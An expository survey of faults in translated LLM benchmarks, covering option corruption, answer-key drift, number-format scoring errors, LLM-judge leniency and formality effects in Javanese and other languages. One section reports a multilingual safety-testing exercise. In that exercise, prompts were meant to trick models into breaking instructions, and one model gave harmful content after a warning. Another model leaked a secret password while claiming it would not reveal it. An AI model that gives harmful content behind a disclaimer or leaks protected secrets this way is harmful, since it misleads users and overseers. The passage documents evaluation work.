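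Yukhymenko and colleagues replaced the verb with *бу(-в/-ла/-ло/-ли)*, which shows every possible ending. The sentence looks odd, but the verb no longer reveals the answer. A translator could instead use two nouns of the same gender and accept a less faithful translation.

Estonian has no grammatical gender, but *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* still reports machine-translated items that a model can solve from grammatical cues. Agreement rules differ between languages, so a reviewer has to check for these cues in each language. Comparing the translation with the English may not reveal them, since each word may be translated correctly.

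### Answers that depend on the language or the country

Some questions are about English itself. If a question asks which of four words rhymes with "bough", the correct answer probably won't rhyme once both words are translated. If the translator leaves the words in English, the item still tests knowledge of English. A translator could write a new rhyming question, but it would no longer be parallel to the original, so a builder who wants comparable scores has to drop the item from every language version.

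Problems with law questions are harder to spot because the questions can translate well. MMLU's professional law questions assume US law. The Romanian version of one says that the *averea* of two dead people sued a company. An estate can sue under US law, but Thellmann and colleagues point out that *averea* means only wealth or property. Even with the right legal term, the answer key would give the outcome in an American court, and a Romanian court might decide differently.

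Adding "under US law" to the question would make the key correct in every country, though the question would still be about American law. The English version would need the same words, or the translations would contain a hint that the original lacks. Han and colleagues dropped such items from MuBench instead.

### Damage to the key and damage to distractors

A broken option can raise or lower a model's score, depending on which option it is. Suppose a model knows the answer to 60% of a set of four-option items and guesses evenly on the rest. Its expected score is 60% plus a quarter of the remaining 40%, or 70%. The table shows its expected score if the same fault affects every item.

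| Fault | Expected score |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| One distractor is empty, and the model ignores it | 73% |
| Two distractors are identical, and the model rules out both | 80% |
| A distractor is identical to the correct option | 40% |
| The correct option is empty, and the model ignores it | 0% |

An empty distractor in a four-option question leaves only three options to guess from. Two identical distractors can make guessing even easier, because a model may rule out both on the grounds that only one option can be correct. When a distractor matches the correct option, a model that would otherwise answer correctly has to choose between two copies and is marked wrong half the time.

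A fault that empties one option at random empties a distractor three times out of four. The expected score is then 0.75 × 73.3%, or 55%, because the loss from emptying the correct option outweighs the small gain from emptying a distractor. Some faults are not random. A grammatical leak, for example, always favours the correct answer if the translator wrote the sentence with that answer in mind. Such faults make *r* larger than *A* in the defective-item formula, so they hide part of a real language gap.

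### The audit of OpenAI's MMMLU

In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tested ten small openly available models in English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi. They audited some items from the professionally translated MMMLU, one of their three benchmarks.

MMMLU has no item identifiers shared across languages, so Yeom and colleagues matched the versions by row position within each subject. Before choosing test items, they excluded all the rows in high-school world history, where the translations did not line up with the English, and every row whose answer key had a different letter in any of the six languages. This removed 238 of the 14,042 rows. MMLU has 237 questions in high-school world history, so only one row in the other subjects seems to have had a differing letter.

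Every item they went on to use therefore had the same key letter in all six languages. Yeom and colleagues told reviewers that the same choices also had to be beside the same letters. The reviewers checked 24 items in each language and found major defects in 38 of the 144, including 23 whose options no longer matched the English ones. In English, 2 of the 24 items had major defects, both because the original key was doubtful. In Chinese and Hindi, the number reached 10 of 24. Of the 120 translated items, 36 (30%) had major defects.

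Most of the defects were mistranslated or corrupted options. Some fractions had turned into dates, so an option such as 3/4 might appear as 4 March. This may have happened because spreadsheet programs make the change automatically. The error can go unnoticed because the question still reads well and the key still has the right letter. EU20 has a similar fault in formal logic, where the Slovene and Estonian versions of two items replace the dot that means "and" with a hyphen, which makes the formula invalid.

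With 10 of 24 items defective, the true defect rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 61%. The study's five authors did the reviewing, and only one of them checked each item. They found one major defect in each of the other two benchmarks, which ask for short written answers and so have no options to corrupt. But Yeom and colleagues had prepared those translations themselves, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and may have judged them more leniently.

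The defects are common enough to affect the language gap. When Yeom and colleagues scored answers by option letter, the ten models averaged 19.8 points higher on English questions than on Hindi ones. With an LLM judge, the gap would have been only 3.8 points. They call the 19.8 points an upper limit on the effect of the question's language. If 10 of 24 items were defective in Hindi and 2 of 24 in English, and the models scored about 65% on sound items and 25% on defective ones, the defective-item formula would give a gap of about 13 points from the defects alone. The real figure is probably lower, because models can still answer some items with a major defect. Even so, defects could account for a large part of the gap, although the test's keys agree almost perfectly.

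### The structural audit of EU20

The audit of EU20 in *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (April 2026) used programs to make four checks on every translated item:

1. The key points to the same option number as in English.
2. No question, option or answer is empty.
3. The item belongs to the same part of the benchmark as in English.
4. The item exists in all 20 languages.

All five benchmarks passed the answer-key check. But of HellaSwag's 10,042 English test items, 327 had empty answer options in at least one language, and 257 of those had them in two or more. HellaSwag's options are fragments that continue an unfinished sentence. According to the audit, this format may have caused DeepL's errors by obscuring where the shared opening ended and each option began.

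The effect on average scores is small. The 327 items account for 1,039 faulty translations out of about 200,000, or half a percent. A model that got all of these wrong would lose only half a point on average across the languages. The audit also found missing content in 678 of the 280,840 translated MMLU items, about a quarter of a percent.

The other two checks found problems with the solved examples that researchers often show a model before the test question. In English ARC, these examples come from the same part of the benchmark as the question, either easy or challenging, but the translated versions mix the two parts. English and translated scores are therefore not quite comparable when the prompt includes examples. In HellaSwag, the translated examples came from the test items themselves, so a model could occasionally see the answer in advance. This adds at most 0.08 points, according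 to the audit. The German version was also missing 63 test items, and the Spanish, French and Italian versions were missing four each.

These checks are easy to run and cover every item, which no human review of EU20 has done. A program could also compare the options within each item and flag exact duplicates like the Slovene one. It would not detect that *Faux* is the wrong French word in a moral question, or that a fraction has become a date, unless someone had written a rule for that fault.

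### Audits of Indian-language benchmarks

Swastik R (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning*, used IndicTrans2 to translate 980 questions about images, mostly from science and maths, into six Indian languages, and nobody corrected the output. A rule protected units such as "s" for seconds by hiding them before translation and restoring them afterwards. The rule also matched the last letter of "Yes", so IndicTrans2 translated only "Ye" and the rule then added the "s" back. In Hindi, the option became "ye s" or "aap s", which means "you s". The error affected all 77 yes/no items in every language.

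If a model avoids a damaged "Yes" option, it loses the point when the answer is "Yes" and gains it when the answer is "No", so the effect on its average score depends on how many items have each answer. Automatic checks flagged the options of 11% to 12% of items across the six languages, and 194 items had a flag on the question or the options in all six. Faults shared by every translation widen the gap between English and each Indian language but have little effect on comparisons among the Indian languages. The eight models averaged 9.8 to 24.9 points lower in the Indian languages than in English, and Swastik R treats these gaps as an upper limit on the effect of language. No native speaker had confirmed the flags, and the checks miss some faults.

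Translation can break an answer key that stores the correct answer as text. MathVista, one of the project's three source benchmarks, has such a key, and in more than 160 of its 195 multiple-choice items, the English answer matched none of the translated options. A scorer that looked for the English text among those options would reject every response to these items. The solution is to find the answer's position in the English list and use that position in every language, provided the order of the options has not changed.

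Translation can also make the answer key wrong for items without answer options. *IndicDBBench* (2026) tests whether models can turn a question into SQL, the language of database queries. If the original question asks for the highest value and the translation asks for the lowest, the stored query no longer answers the translated question. Two native speakers judged whether each sampled translation had the same meaning as the English, and a third settled disagreements. From these judgments, *IndicDBBench* estimates that the meaning had changed in 5.0% of Hindi questions and 12.7% of Marathi ones, with an average of 8.0% across five languages. In every language except Marathi, 76% to 89% of these errors were in translations that had passed an automatic COMET check.

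NVIDIA and AI4Bharat audited MILU, whose questions come mainly from Indian exams. They removed some faulty items and repaired others.

| Fault in MILU | Items removed | Items repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete question | 2,234 | 37 |
| Translation defect | 525 | 482 |
| Missing figure or passage | 480 | 0 |
| Malformed question | 172 | 232 |
| Duplicate options | 156 | 0 |

Translation caused only a minority of these faults. Many questions refer to a missing chart, or have options that refer to missing numbered statements. Three models scored 1.4 to 1.6 points higher on the cleaned version. The gain was larger in languages where more items needed fixing, so the faults had distorted comparisons between languages as well as lowered the average.

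They also audited IndicIFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions about the form of a response. It has no answer letters. Programs decide whether the model obeyed, and all the listed faults were in these programs. In 2,171 rows, the program silently failed to check one instruction. In 379 rows, a check on how often a letter appears replaced letters outside the English alphabet with random Latin ones, so it tested an instruction the model had never received. Both audits cover benchmarks with content written in Indian languages, and IndicIFEval's original prompts had many more flagged rows than its translated ones.

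### Errors in the English key

Errors in the English answer key carry over into the translation. MMLU's virology questions are particularly unreliable. Researchers found errors in 57% of those they analysed, including wrong keys, unclear questions and items with more than one correct answer.

A wrong key, like other source anomalies, hardly affects the gap between languages unless someone corrects it in only one version. Suppose 4% of the keys are wrong and researchers fix them in English but not in the translations. A model that answers every item correctly in every language will then score 100% in English and 96% elsewhere, a 4-point gap created by the correction.

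Translators can cause the same problem without noticing. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat also translated MBPP, a benchmark of programming tasks whose answer key is a set of tests for the model's code. One English description mentions a dictionary, but the reference program expects a list (a different way of storing data). Language models sometimes rewrote such descriptions to fit the code, which made the translated task clearer than the original.

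Checking the English items before translation, as MMLU-ProX did, avoids both problems. This takes the same work however many languages are added, whereas a fault found after translation into 28 languages must be corrected in the English original and all 28 translations. The check should include solving each item without seeing the key, since a reviewer who knows the intended answer may not notice that another option is also correct.

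### Translating and repairing whole items

Translating the question and its options in a single request prevents many of the faults above. A program is less likely to translate "Only I" as "only me" when the request includes the numbered statements, and it can keep the options distinct when the request includes all of them. Yukhymenko and colleagues recommend joint translation for this reason. They criticise Global-MMLU for translating questions and answers separately, which left grammatical mismatches in Ukrainian.

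Models scored higher on the new translations, but this doesn't show how much joint translation helped, because the new versions were also made with newer models and a more elaborate procedure. On Winogrande, repairing broken options should raise scores, while removing grammatical clues to the answer should lower them. In Ukrainian, Google's Gemma 3 12B dropped from 61.9% to 58.0%, while the three other models gained between 2.3 and 5.5 points. A better test would use the same model to translate the same items both jointly and separately, and have native speakers count the faults in each set.

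Translating the question and options together can still leave errors. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat sent whole items to language models, with a separate prompt for each benchmark. A program checked that the number and order of the options had not changed, and a language model graded each translation. Items that scored below 98 out of 100 went back for correction, and the number with major or critical errors fell from 1,721 to 170. Native speakers then reviewed all items that still failed and a random 20% of those that passed. They judged only 73.1% of the passing items they reviewed valid. This share ranged from 46.6% in Tamil to 95.9% in Nepali, although different reviewers may have applied different standards.

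Corrections from this review went into the final benchmark, but 80% of the passing items had no human review. If the sample is representative, about a quarter of those also contain something a native speaker would reject. Many of these faults may not affect the answer key, since untranslated technical terms were among the most common. To separate the harmless faults from the serious ones, a reviewer could ask whether a competent student who saw only the translation could reach the same correct answer, a question Swastik R includes in a plan for future reviews.

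Shared item identifiers make faults easier to trace. When builders match items by row number, one missing row shifts every later item, so each is compared with its neighbour. Comparing key letters will expose a long run of shifted rows, but with four options about a quarter of the letters will still agree by chance. The scores in each language can still be sound if every row has its own correct key, but researchers can't tell which items a model solves in English and fails in Hindi. The EU20 team used identifiers to find the damaged items, retranslated only their faulty fields and logged every change.

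Some items can't be repaired. Dropping them from every language, as Han and colleagues did, removes more of the test as the number of languages grows. Only half a percent of EU20's translated HellaSwag items had missing content, but dropping each affected item from every language would remove 3.3% of the test. In Swastik R's benchmark, 693 of the 980 items had no flags in any language, so keeping only those would discard 29%. Repairing the translation is usually better when the English item is sound. When the English item is wrong, every language has to be corrected in the same release, under a new version number, so that nobody compares a score on the corrected English test with one on the uncorrected Hindi test.

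## Scoring answers given in different languages

A model can lose the point for a correct answer even when the item is well translated and its answer key is right. The scorer has to recognise the answer in whatever form the model writes it, and a scorer designed for English may fail to do so in another language. A scorer can also accept wrong answers, which may hide a performance gap between languages.

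### Correct answers that a scorer rejects

Number formats cause many of these failures. Much of Europe uses a comma as the decimal mark and a dot or a space to separate thousands, so a German reads 2.000 as two thousand. A widely used scoring program for MGSM, from the data-science site Kaggle, is written for the English format. It finds the word "Answer", or its equivalent in the test language, deletes every comma after it and takes the last number. If that number has a decimal point, the program drops any zeros at the end.

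A team at Google, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, replaced this program with one that takes the last number anywhere in the response. It converts Bengali digits, drops a final ",00" or ".00", and then deletes all commas, dots and spaces. The two programs read the same correct answers differently:

| Response | Meaning | Kaggle's program | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
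| 2,000 | two thousand, English style | 2000 | 2000 |
| 2.000 | two thousand, German style | 2 | 2000 |
| 2 000 | two thousand, French style | 000 | 2000 |
| 18,00 | eighteen, as a French price | 1800 | 18 |
| ১৮ | eighteen, in Bengali digits | no match | 18 |

The replacement works because every answer in MGSM is a whole number. It would turn a decimal answer such as 12.5 into 125, and Peter and colleagues warn that other tests need their own version of it.

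Kaggle's program also returns nothing if the keyword is missing. A model that solves a problem in French but ends with "Answer: 18" instead of "Réponse: 18" gets no credit.

Names cause similar trouble in tests with short written answers. The Finnish for "in Helsinki" is *Helsingissä*, so a program that searches for "Helsinki" won't find it. Names from other scripts have several spellings, so English benchmarks often list aliases, or alternative answers that also count as correct. TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, has such lists, but in the six-language version that Yeom and colleagues prepared, the aliases existed only in English. A program matching text against these lists could accept several English spellings of Tchaikovsky but only one French spelling.

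Models also reply in the wrong language. Reviewers checked 972 responses for Yeom and colleagues and found that only 61.4% were in the language the prompt requested. A correct answer in the wrong language shows that the model knows the fact, but it may be useless to the person who asked, so whether it should count depends on what the score is for. The choice also affects the measured advantage of asking in English. When asked to reply in a language other than English, models scored 11.7 points higher on TriviaQA if the question was in English. Among replies in the requested language, the advantage was 8.1 points. A benchmark can score correctness and reply language separately.

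### The French gap on MGSM

Peter and colleagues ran 11 models once each on the original MGSM with Kaggle's program. Every model scored at least 94% in English, and none scored above 91.2% in French. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English, 95.2% in Swahili and 80.0% in French. Models have far more French than Swahili text to learn from, so the lower French scores pointed to a problem with the test.

The team then corrected the questions and changed the scorer, and tested each change separately. GPT-5's scores were:

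| Questions | Scorer | English | French | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Kaggle | 97.6% | 80.0% | 17.6 points |
| Original | Replacement | 97.6% | 90.0% | 7.6 points |
| Corrected | Kaggle | 99.6% | 88.0% | 11.6 points |
| Corrected | Replacement | 99.6% | 98.4% | 1.2 points |

The new scorer raised the French score by 10 points, and correcting the questions then added another 8.4. The remaining gap is three questions out of 250, which could easily be due to chance.

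The scorer caused most of the error in the Bengali results. Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model, often wrote its answers in Bengali digits and scored 45.2% with Kaggle's program. The new scorer alone raised this to 86.4%, and correcting the questions raised it to 91.2%. Kaggle's program had also wrongly ranked the smaller Gemma 3 12B higher, at 74.0%. With the new scorer and the original questions, the larger model led by 86.4% to 80.8%.

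The new scorer changed no model's German score, so the improvement there came entirely from the questions. Professional translators had written the German version, but it contained several serious errors:

- "Every second glass" at a reduced price became "each additional glass".
- A question about how many girls were not in the girl scouts asked how many were.
- Rounding to the nearest dollar became rounding up.
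- "5 less" became "5 times less".

In another item, "Tuesday" had become "Thursday", but most models worked out what it meant and answered correctly.

### How Peter and colleagues repaired the questions

Peter and colleagues used models to find the faulty items:

1. Several models answered every translated question.
2. If most of the strong models failed a question, Gemini 2.5 Pro translated it again, and Gemini checked that the new version kept all the relevant facts.
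3. The models tried the new version. If they still failed, the team repeated the process or, if the English was ambiguous, rewrote the English question.

The team changed 22 of the 250 English questions. One question had a wrong answer key. The question said that Adrien earned 30% more than Lylah, but the key of 95,200 is correct only if Lylah earned 30% less than Adrien. As written, the answer is about 99,077. Other questions had more than one reasonable answer. In one, John orders pizza for 20 friends, and it isn't clear whether John is one of the 20. Another asks how long it takes to prepare some potatoes without saying whether the answer should be in minutes or seconds. The team released the corrected test as MGSM-Rev2. Because some English questions changed, its scores are not strictly comparable with older MGSM results.

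Using strong models' failures to choose which items to repair could favour those models, because a translation error that doesn't stop them from answering correctly stays in the test and may still mislead a weaker model. The "Thursday" error was found only because a person read the item. However, the results show little sign of such an advantage. With the new scorer, the corrected questions raised GPT-5's average across the ten translated languages by 5.6 points, compared with 6.3 for the much smaller GPT OSS 20B and 5.3 for Gemma 3 12B.

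The method is a bigger problem for comparisons with English. Suppose most strong models fail a good Telugu question because their Telugu is weak. The procedure would have Gemini rewrite the question until they could solve it, so a real weakness would disappear from the results. As with the repairs to the Spanish MMLU, some failures would also have disappeared just because the models got a second attempt. The near-perfect scores on MGSM-Rev2 therefore partly result from how the team made it. Native speakers could test this by checking all 2,500 translated questions without knowing which ones the models had failed.

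Even so, the German errors and the number formats are real faults and explain a large part of the original gaps. Peter and colleagues also point out that MGSM scores are now close to the ceiling in every language, so harder tests may still show differences between languages in strong models. Some weaker models have large gaps even on the corrected test. For example, GPT OSS 20B scores 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili.

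### How an LLM judge can hide a gap

An LLM judge avoids many problems with number formats and spelling because it can recognise the same answer in different forms. Yeom and colleagues used M-Prometheus-14B, an openly available model trained to grade text in many languages. Given the question, the response and a reference answer, it scored the response from 1 to 5, and scores of 4 and 5 counted as correct. Yeom and colleagues instructed it to accept other spellings, added grammatical particles and answers in another language.

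The judge accepted far too many responses to the multiple-choice questions of MMMLU. In a sample checked by human reviewers, it accepted 66.0% of responses, while the reviewers accepted 37.9%. The reviewers rejected even responses that chose the right option for a wrong reason. But the judge also accepted 55 responses that had chosen the wrong option, out of roughly 150. A simple program that compared option letters agreed with the reviewers about the chosen option 98.1% of the time.

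The judge's leniency would have hidden most of the 19.8-point gap between English and Hindi questions, leaving only 3.8 points. A little algebra shows how this can happen. Let *A* be the share of responses that are correct, *s* the share of correct responses that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of wrong responses that it accepts. Then

share judged correct = *sA* + *f*(1 − *A*).

If *s* and *f* are the same in both languages, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by (*s* − *f*). The reviewed sample suggests that *s* was about 0.93 and *f* about 0.37, which would shrink a 19.8-point gap to about 11 points. The measured gap was much smaller than that, so the judge was probably also more lenient with answers to Hindi questions.

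Translation defects inflate the 19.8-point figure, but the judge's lower figure doesn't correct for them, because it comes largely from accepting wrong answers.

On LSQA, a set of questions with short written answers, the same judge was too strict with Hindi responses. It accepted English responses at the same rate as the reviewers did, but its acceptance rate for Hindi was 14 percentage points lower than theirs. Each figure is based on about 50 responses and could be off by about 10 points. If the difference is real, the judge's errors would hide a gap between languages on one benchmark and widen it on another. Part of the problem was that Yeom and colleagues counted a response as wrong when the judge gave it the middle score or returned an unreadable verdict. This happened for 11.4% of responses when the prompt requested Hindi, and for at most 7.3% when it requested any other language.

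### Consistency of LLM judges across languages

*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested whether LLM judges give the same verdict on the same answer in different languages. It used five parallel benchmarks, covering 25 languages in total, and five judges, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The judges graded only reference answers, so they should have accepted every one.

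They measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ),

where *P* is how often the verdicts in two languages match and *P*ₑ is how often they would match by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The average was about 0.3, and Fu and Liu concluded that LLM judges are not yet reliable for multilingual evaluation.

Kappa can make a judge look worse than it is, though. On a reading test, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers but had a kappa of only 0.14. At that acceptance rate, *P*ₑ is about 95%, so a few scattered errors are enough to lower kappa. Solving the formula for *P* shows that GPT-3.5's verdicts in two languages matched about 96% of the time.

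The results on MGSM are more worrying. The same calculation gives about 80% for GPT-4o and 59% for Llama 3.3, and the latter is only a little better than chance. But Fu and Liu used the original MGSM, without the corrections by Peter and colleagues. If a translation error had changed the right answer, a judge was correct to reject the reference answer.

Larger judges were not reliably more consistent. Asking GPT-4o to explain its verdicts helped somewhat, raising its kappa on the reading test from 0.25 to 0.32 with one set of instructions. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) points out that Fu and Liu tried different prompts with only one judge. Fu and Liu also recommend a majority vote among three openly available judges, but on yes-or-no verdicts the vote was more consistent than the best of the three on only two of the five benchmarks.

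The experiment gave the judges only correct answers, so it couldn't detect a judge that accepts wrong ones, which was M-Prometheus's main fault on MMMLU. A judge that accepted every answer would have scored perfectly. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) therefore reports accuracy alongside consistency, and higher consistency didn't mean higher accuracy. Its basic judge was most consistent on MMLU-ProX, with a kappa of 0.55, but was right only 56% of the time. On a story-completion test, it was right 74% of the time with a kappa of 0.24.

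### Human and automated judgments of safety

Deciding whether a response is safe is harder than matching it to an answer key. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of an exercise in early 2025, in which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested two models in ten languages. The participants translated prompts about crime, privacy and copyright, and prompts meant to trick a model into breaking its instructions. A third model, and then people, judged whether each response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal.

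The judge and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, including English, they disagreed on no more than 5%. The most common disagreements were over responses that began with a warning but then gave harmful information, which the judge accepted because of the warning.

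The Japanese team published detailed counts for 400 responses from each model. Annotators found 81 unacceptable responses from the first model, and the judge caught 41 of them. For the second model, the judge caught 11 of 30. It never rejected a response that the annotators had accepted. Its errors made both models look safer and more alike than they were. The difference in their rates of unacceptable responses was 12.75 percentage points according to the annotators and 7.5 according to the judge.

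Most of the other Japanese disagreements were about refusals. The judge had similar trouble in Farsi, where it missed refusals unless they came at the beginning of the response. Models refusing in English tended to open with "I cannot", while in Farsi they often began with an explanation. In Swahili, the judge labelled a response as no refusal although it began *Samahani, siwezi* ("Sorry, I can't"). It also made the opposite error in Swahili, since it counted more refusals overall than the annotators did.

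The judge could also be too literal. In one French test, a model had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It replied that it couldn't reveal the password but could confirm that it wasn't "Delta012". The judge marked the password as safe, even though the reply contained it.

The differences between languages are hard to interpret. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, so the Telugu figure is weak evidence of how well the judge reads Telugu. Farsi and Telugu each had a single annotator, and a strict annotator would disagree with the judge more often. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and one changed their mind on a second reading. The Japanese team notes that annotators could see the judge's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree.

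Agreement was higher in *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), where judges decided whether models had complied with or refused requests to write misinformation. The judges matched human annotators more than 85% of the time in most languages, but did noticeably worse in Igbo.

### Validating a scorer in each language

Researchers often skip this kind of check. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used LLM judges in multilingual work or in languages with little training text. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human judgments or known answers in at least one language, and eight did no check. Some of the 23 checked only English, where a judge is least likely to fail. One group built a judge for dialogue in five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English.

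A check of a program that extracts answers can start with a list of correct answers in every format that speakers of the language use, including local digits and separators. The program should accept them all. It should also report how often it finds no answer in each language. Yeom and colleagues' program for extracting answer letters found none in 0.9% to 2.3% of responses, depending on the language of the question. That difference is too small to explain a 19.8-point gap. If a program finds no answer much more often in one language, someone should read those responses before interpreting the score.

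To check an LLM judge, a builder needs a sample of responses in each language, labelled by people who read that language well. Yeom and colleagues chose their sample before the judging was finished and hid the judge's verdicts and the models' names from the reviewers. The sample has to include plenty of wrong answers to measure *f*. Strong models may not make enough mistakes, but a builder can add responses from weaker models or edit correct responses to make them wrong. With 200 wrong answers in a language and an *f* of about 10%, the estimate would be accurate to within about 4 percentage points.

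Overall agreement isn't enough, because it combines two kinds of error that affect the score in opposite directions. With separate estimates of *s* and *f*, a researcher can rearrange the earlier formula to correct the score:

*A* = (share judged correct − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Suppose a judge accepts 66% of a model's English responses and 60% of its Hindi ones, and *s* is 0.95 in both languages. If *f* is 0.05 in English and 0.30 in Hindi, the corrected scores are 68% and 46%, so the gap grows from 6 points to 22. The correction also magnifies any error in the estimates, especially when *s* and *f* are close, so it is better to replace a judge that accepts wrong answers nearly as often as correct ones. For multiple-choice items, a program that reads the option letter is usually the better scorer.

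A second check is to give the judge the same answer in two languages and see whether its verdict changes. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) does this with pairs of answers in English and Chinese. The test needs no human labels once the translations are known to be good, but it won't reveal an error that the judge makes in both languages.

Researchers should repeat these checks when they test a new model, because the errors depend on how a model writes. On the original French questions, Kaggle's number format lowered GPT-5's score by 10 points but did not lower DeepSeek V3's.

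## Formality and politeness in the wording of questions

English speakers can ask a friend and a judge the same question in the same words, but speakers of many other languages would change the wording. Translators working into those languages have to decide how formally to address the reader, a choice that the English item leaves open. A translation can depend on this choice even if it is accurate and has the right answer key and a reliable scorer.

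### Register, politeness and dialect

Register is the form of a language that suits the situation and the person addressed. It overlaps with politeness because the wrong register can offend, but the two can vary separately. A German can politely ask a friend for help with the informal *du* (*Kannst du mir bitte helfen?*) and insult a stranger with the formal *Sie* (*Sie Idiot!*). Rudeness usually lies in the content, such as an insult or a threat. Register also differs from dialect, which depends on where speakers come from or which group they belong to. A person can speak casually to a child and formally to a boss in the same dialect.

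Translations of "Where are you going?" show how much the choice can change:

| Language | Casual | Formal |
|---|---|---|
| German | *Wohin gehst du?* | *Wohin gehen Sie?* |
| French | *Où vas-tu ?* | *Où allez-vous ?* |
| Korean | *Eodi ga?* | *Eodi gayo?* or *Eodi gamnikka?* |
| Japanese | *Doko ni iku?* | *Dochira e irasshaimasu ka?* |
| Javanese | *Kowe arep menyang ngendi?* | *Panjenengan badhe tindak pundi?* |

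French and German each have two words for "you", and the verb changes to match. The Korean question has no word for "you", and its verb ending shows the speech level. Korean traditionally has six speech levels. *LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of Korean assistants for cars, describes the three most common today: *hae* among family and close friends, *haeyo* in most polite conversation, and *hapsyo* with strangers or in formal reports. Japanese has *keigo*, a system of verb forms and special words that show respect for the other person or modesty about oneself. The two Javanese questions, one in casual *ngoko* and one in formal *krama*, share no words.

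Register also affects more of a benchmark in some languages than in others. "What is the capital of Peru?" doesn't address anyone, so a German translator has to choose between informal and formal wording only in the instruction to answer it (*Beantworte* or *Beantworten Sie*). In Korean and Japanese, nearly every complete sentence ends in a verb form that shows its level of politeness, and in Javanese the choice affects ordinary vocabulary as well. Even with English instructions, which Han and colleagues offer as an option in MuBench, translators into these languages still have to choose a register for the question.

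### Unrecorded choices

If a benchmark's builders don't specify a register, each translator or translation program picks one. *JP-TL-Bench (2026)*, a test of translation between Japanese and English, notes that systems translating into Japanese often write too casually or misuse *keigo* unless someone controls the formality. In *Using natural language prompts for machine translation (2022)*, Google Translate used the informal form of "you" in a Spanish example with no hint of the speakers' relationship. When the researchers added a cue for formality, the program switched to the formal form, but it also replaced the verb *sacaste* ("took out") with the more formal *obtuvo* ("obtained"). Asking for a different register can therefore change other words too, some of which may be harder for a model.

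The choice can also vary within one language. *DiaBLa (2019)* examined English and French dialogues translated by two older programs. In most of the scenarios, both speakers should have used the same French pronoun throughout. Where two consecutive sentences both contained *tu* or *vous*, the simpler program switched between the pronouns in 58 of 134 cases. The other program, which took pairs of consecutive sentences into account, switched in 45 of 128. A benchmark translated one item at a time could mix the pronouns in a similar way, since the program would have no record of which one it used in the previous item.

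Suppose a benchmark uses *du* in German, *hapsyo* in Korean and *ngoko* in Javanese because its translators happened to choose those forms. If a model responds differently to different registers, comparing its scores across these languages also compares the translators' choices. Readers could not separate the effect of language from the effect of register, because the benchmark has only one version of each item in each language.

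### LoraxBench's formal and casual versions

To measure the effect of formality, a benchmark needs the same items in two registers. *LORAXBENCH* (Aji and Cohn, 2025) has them for Javanese, Sundanese and Madurese. Professional translators, all native speakers, translated Indonesian test questions into 19 local languages of Indonesia, and for these three they produced both a casual and a formal version. The guidelines described the casual register as the one people use with friends, and the formal register as the one they use with parents, bosses, teachers and strangers. A second native speaker checked every entry, and a program flagged unusual lengths and mismatched numbers for review.

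The formal and casual versions differ greatly in wording. For example, "me" in Javanese is *kula* in the formal register and *aku* in the casual, and "want" in Sundanese is *badé* or *arék*, respectively. Aji and Cohn compared the versions with BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences on which identical texts score 100. The scores were 8.0 for Javanese, 13.0 for Sundanese and 7.3 for Madurese. These are very low for sentences that mean the same thing, though register doesn't account for all of the difference, because two translators working in the same register would also choose different words.

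Aji and Cohn then tested about 20 models, from small open ones to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They write that casual Javanese was easier across all models and tasks, and that Sundanese and Madurese showed no consistent pattern. Their full results are less uniform for Javanese and more regular for Madurese than they describe. The table counts the models that scored higher on the casual version.

| Task | Models tested | Javanese | Madurese | Sundanese |
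|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a cause or effect | 21 | 15 | 18 | 16 |
| Inference | 21 | 18 | 17 | 3 |
| Questions about a passage | 21 | 16 | 17 | 12 |
| The same questions without the passage | 21 | 18 | 17 | 13 |
| Questions about Indonesian culture | 20 | 15 | 9 | 14 |
| Translation into Indonesian | 20 | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 124 | 100 | 80 | 60 |

Models scored higher with casual Javanese in 100 of 124 comparisons, with three ties. The Madurese results resemble the Javanese ones on the first four tasks but reverse for translation. In Sundanese, the two registers are almost even overall, but only because large differences between tasks cancel out. Many of the individual differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the models are not independent, since several are modified versions of Google's Gemma. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain why 18 of 21 models scored higher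 with casual Javanese on inference, where the average difference was 3.2 percentage points.

For some models the difference was much larger, and it could change a comparison between languages. On the inference task, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B scored as follows:

| Language | Casual | Formal |
|---|---|---|
| Javanese | 64.7% | 54.2% |
| Sundanese | 63.6% | 66.0% |

The model would score about equally well in both languages on a benchmark that used the casual register, but almost 12 points lower in Javanese on one that used the formal register. Both sets of translations come from the same project and contain the same questions, so a reader who saw only the formal result would probably attribute the gap to weak Javanese in general.

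Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the strongest models in the study, was much steadier in Javanese. Its scores in the two registers were within 2 points of each other on all six tasks, and the formal version was slightly ahead on three. But when it translated Sundanese into Indonesian, its score for overlap with a reference translation was 88.2 on the formal version and 78.6 on the casual one. This may be because the translators kept closer to the Indonesian original when writing formally, which would have made the original easier to recover, but Aji and Cohn don't test this.

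### Rare registers and training data

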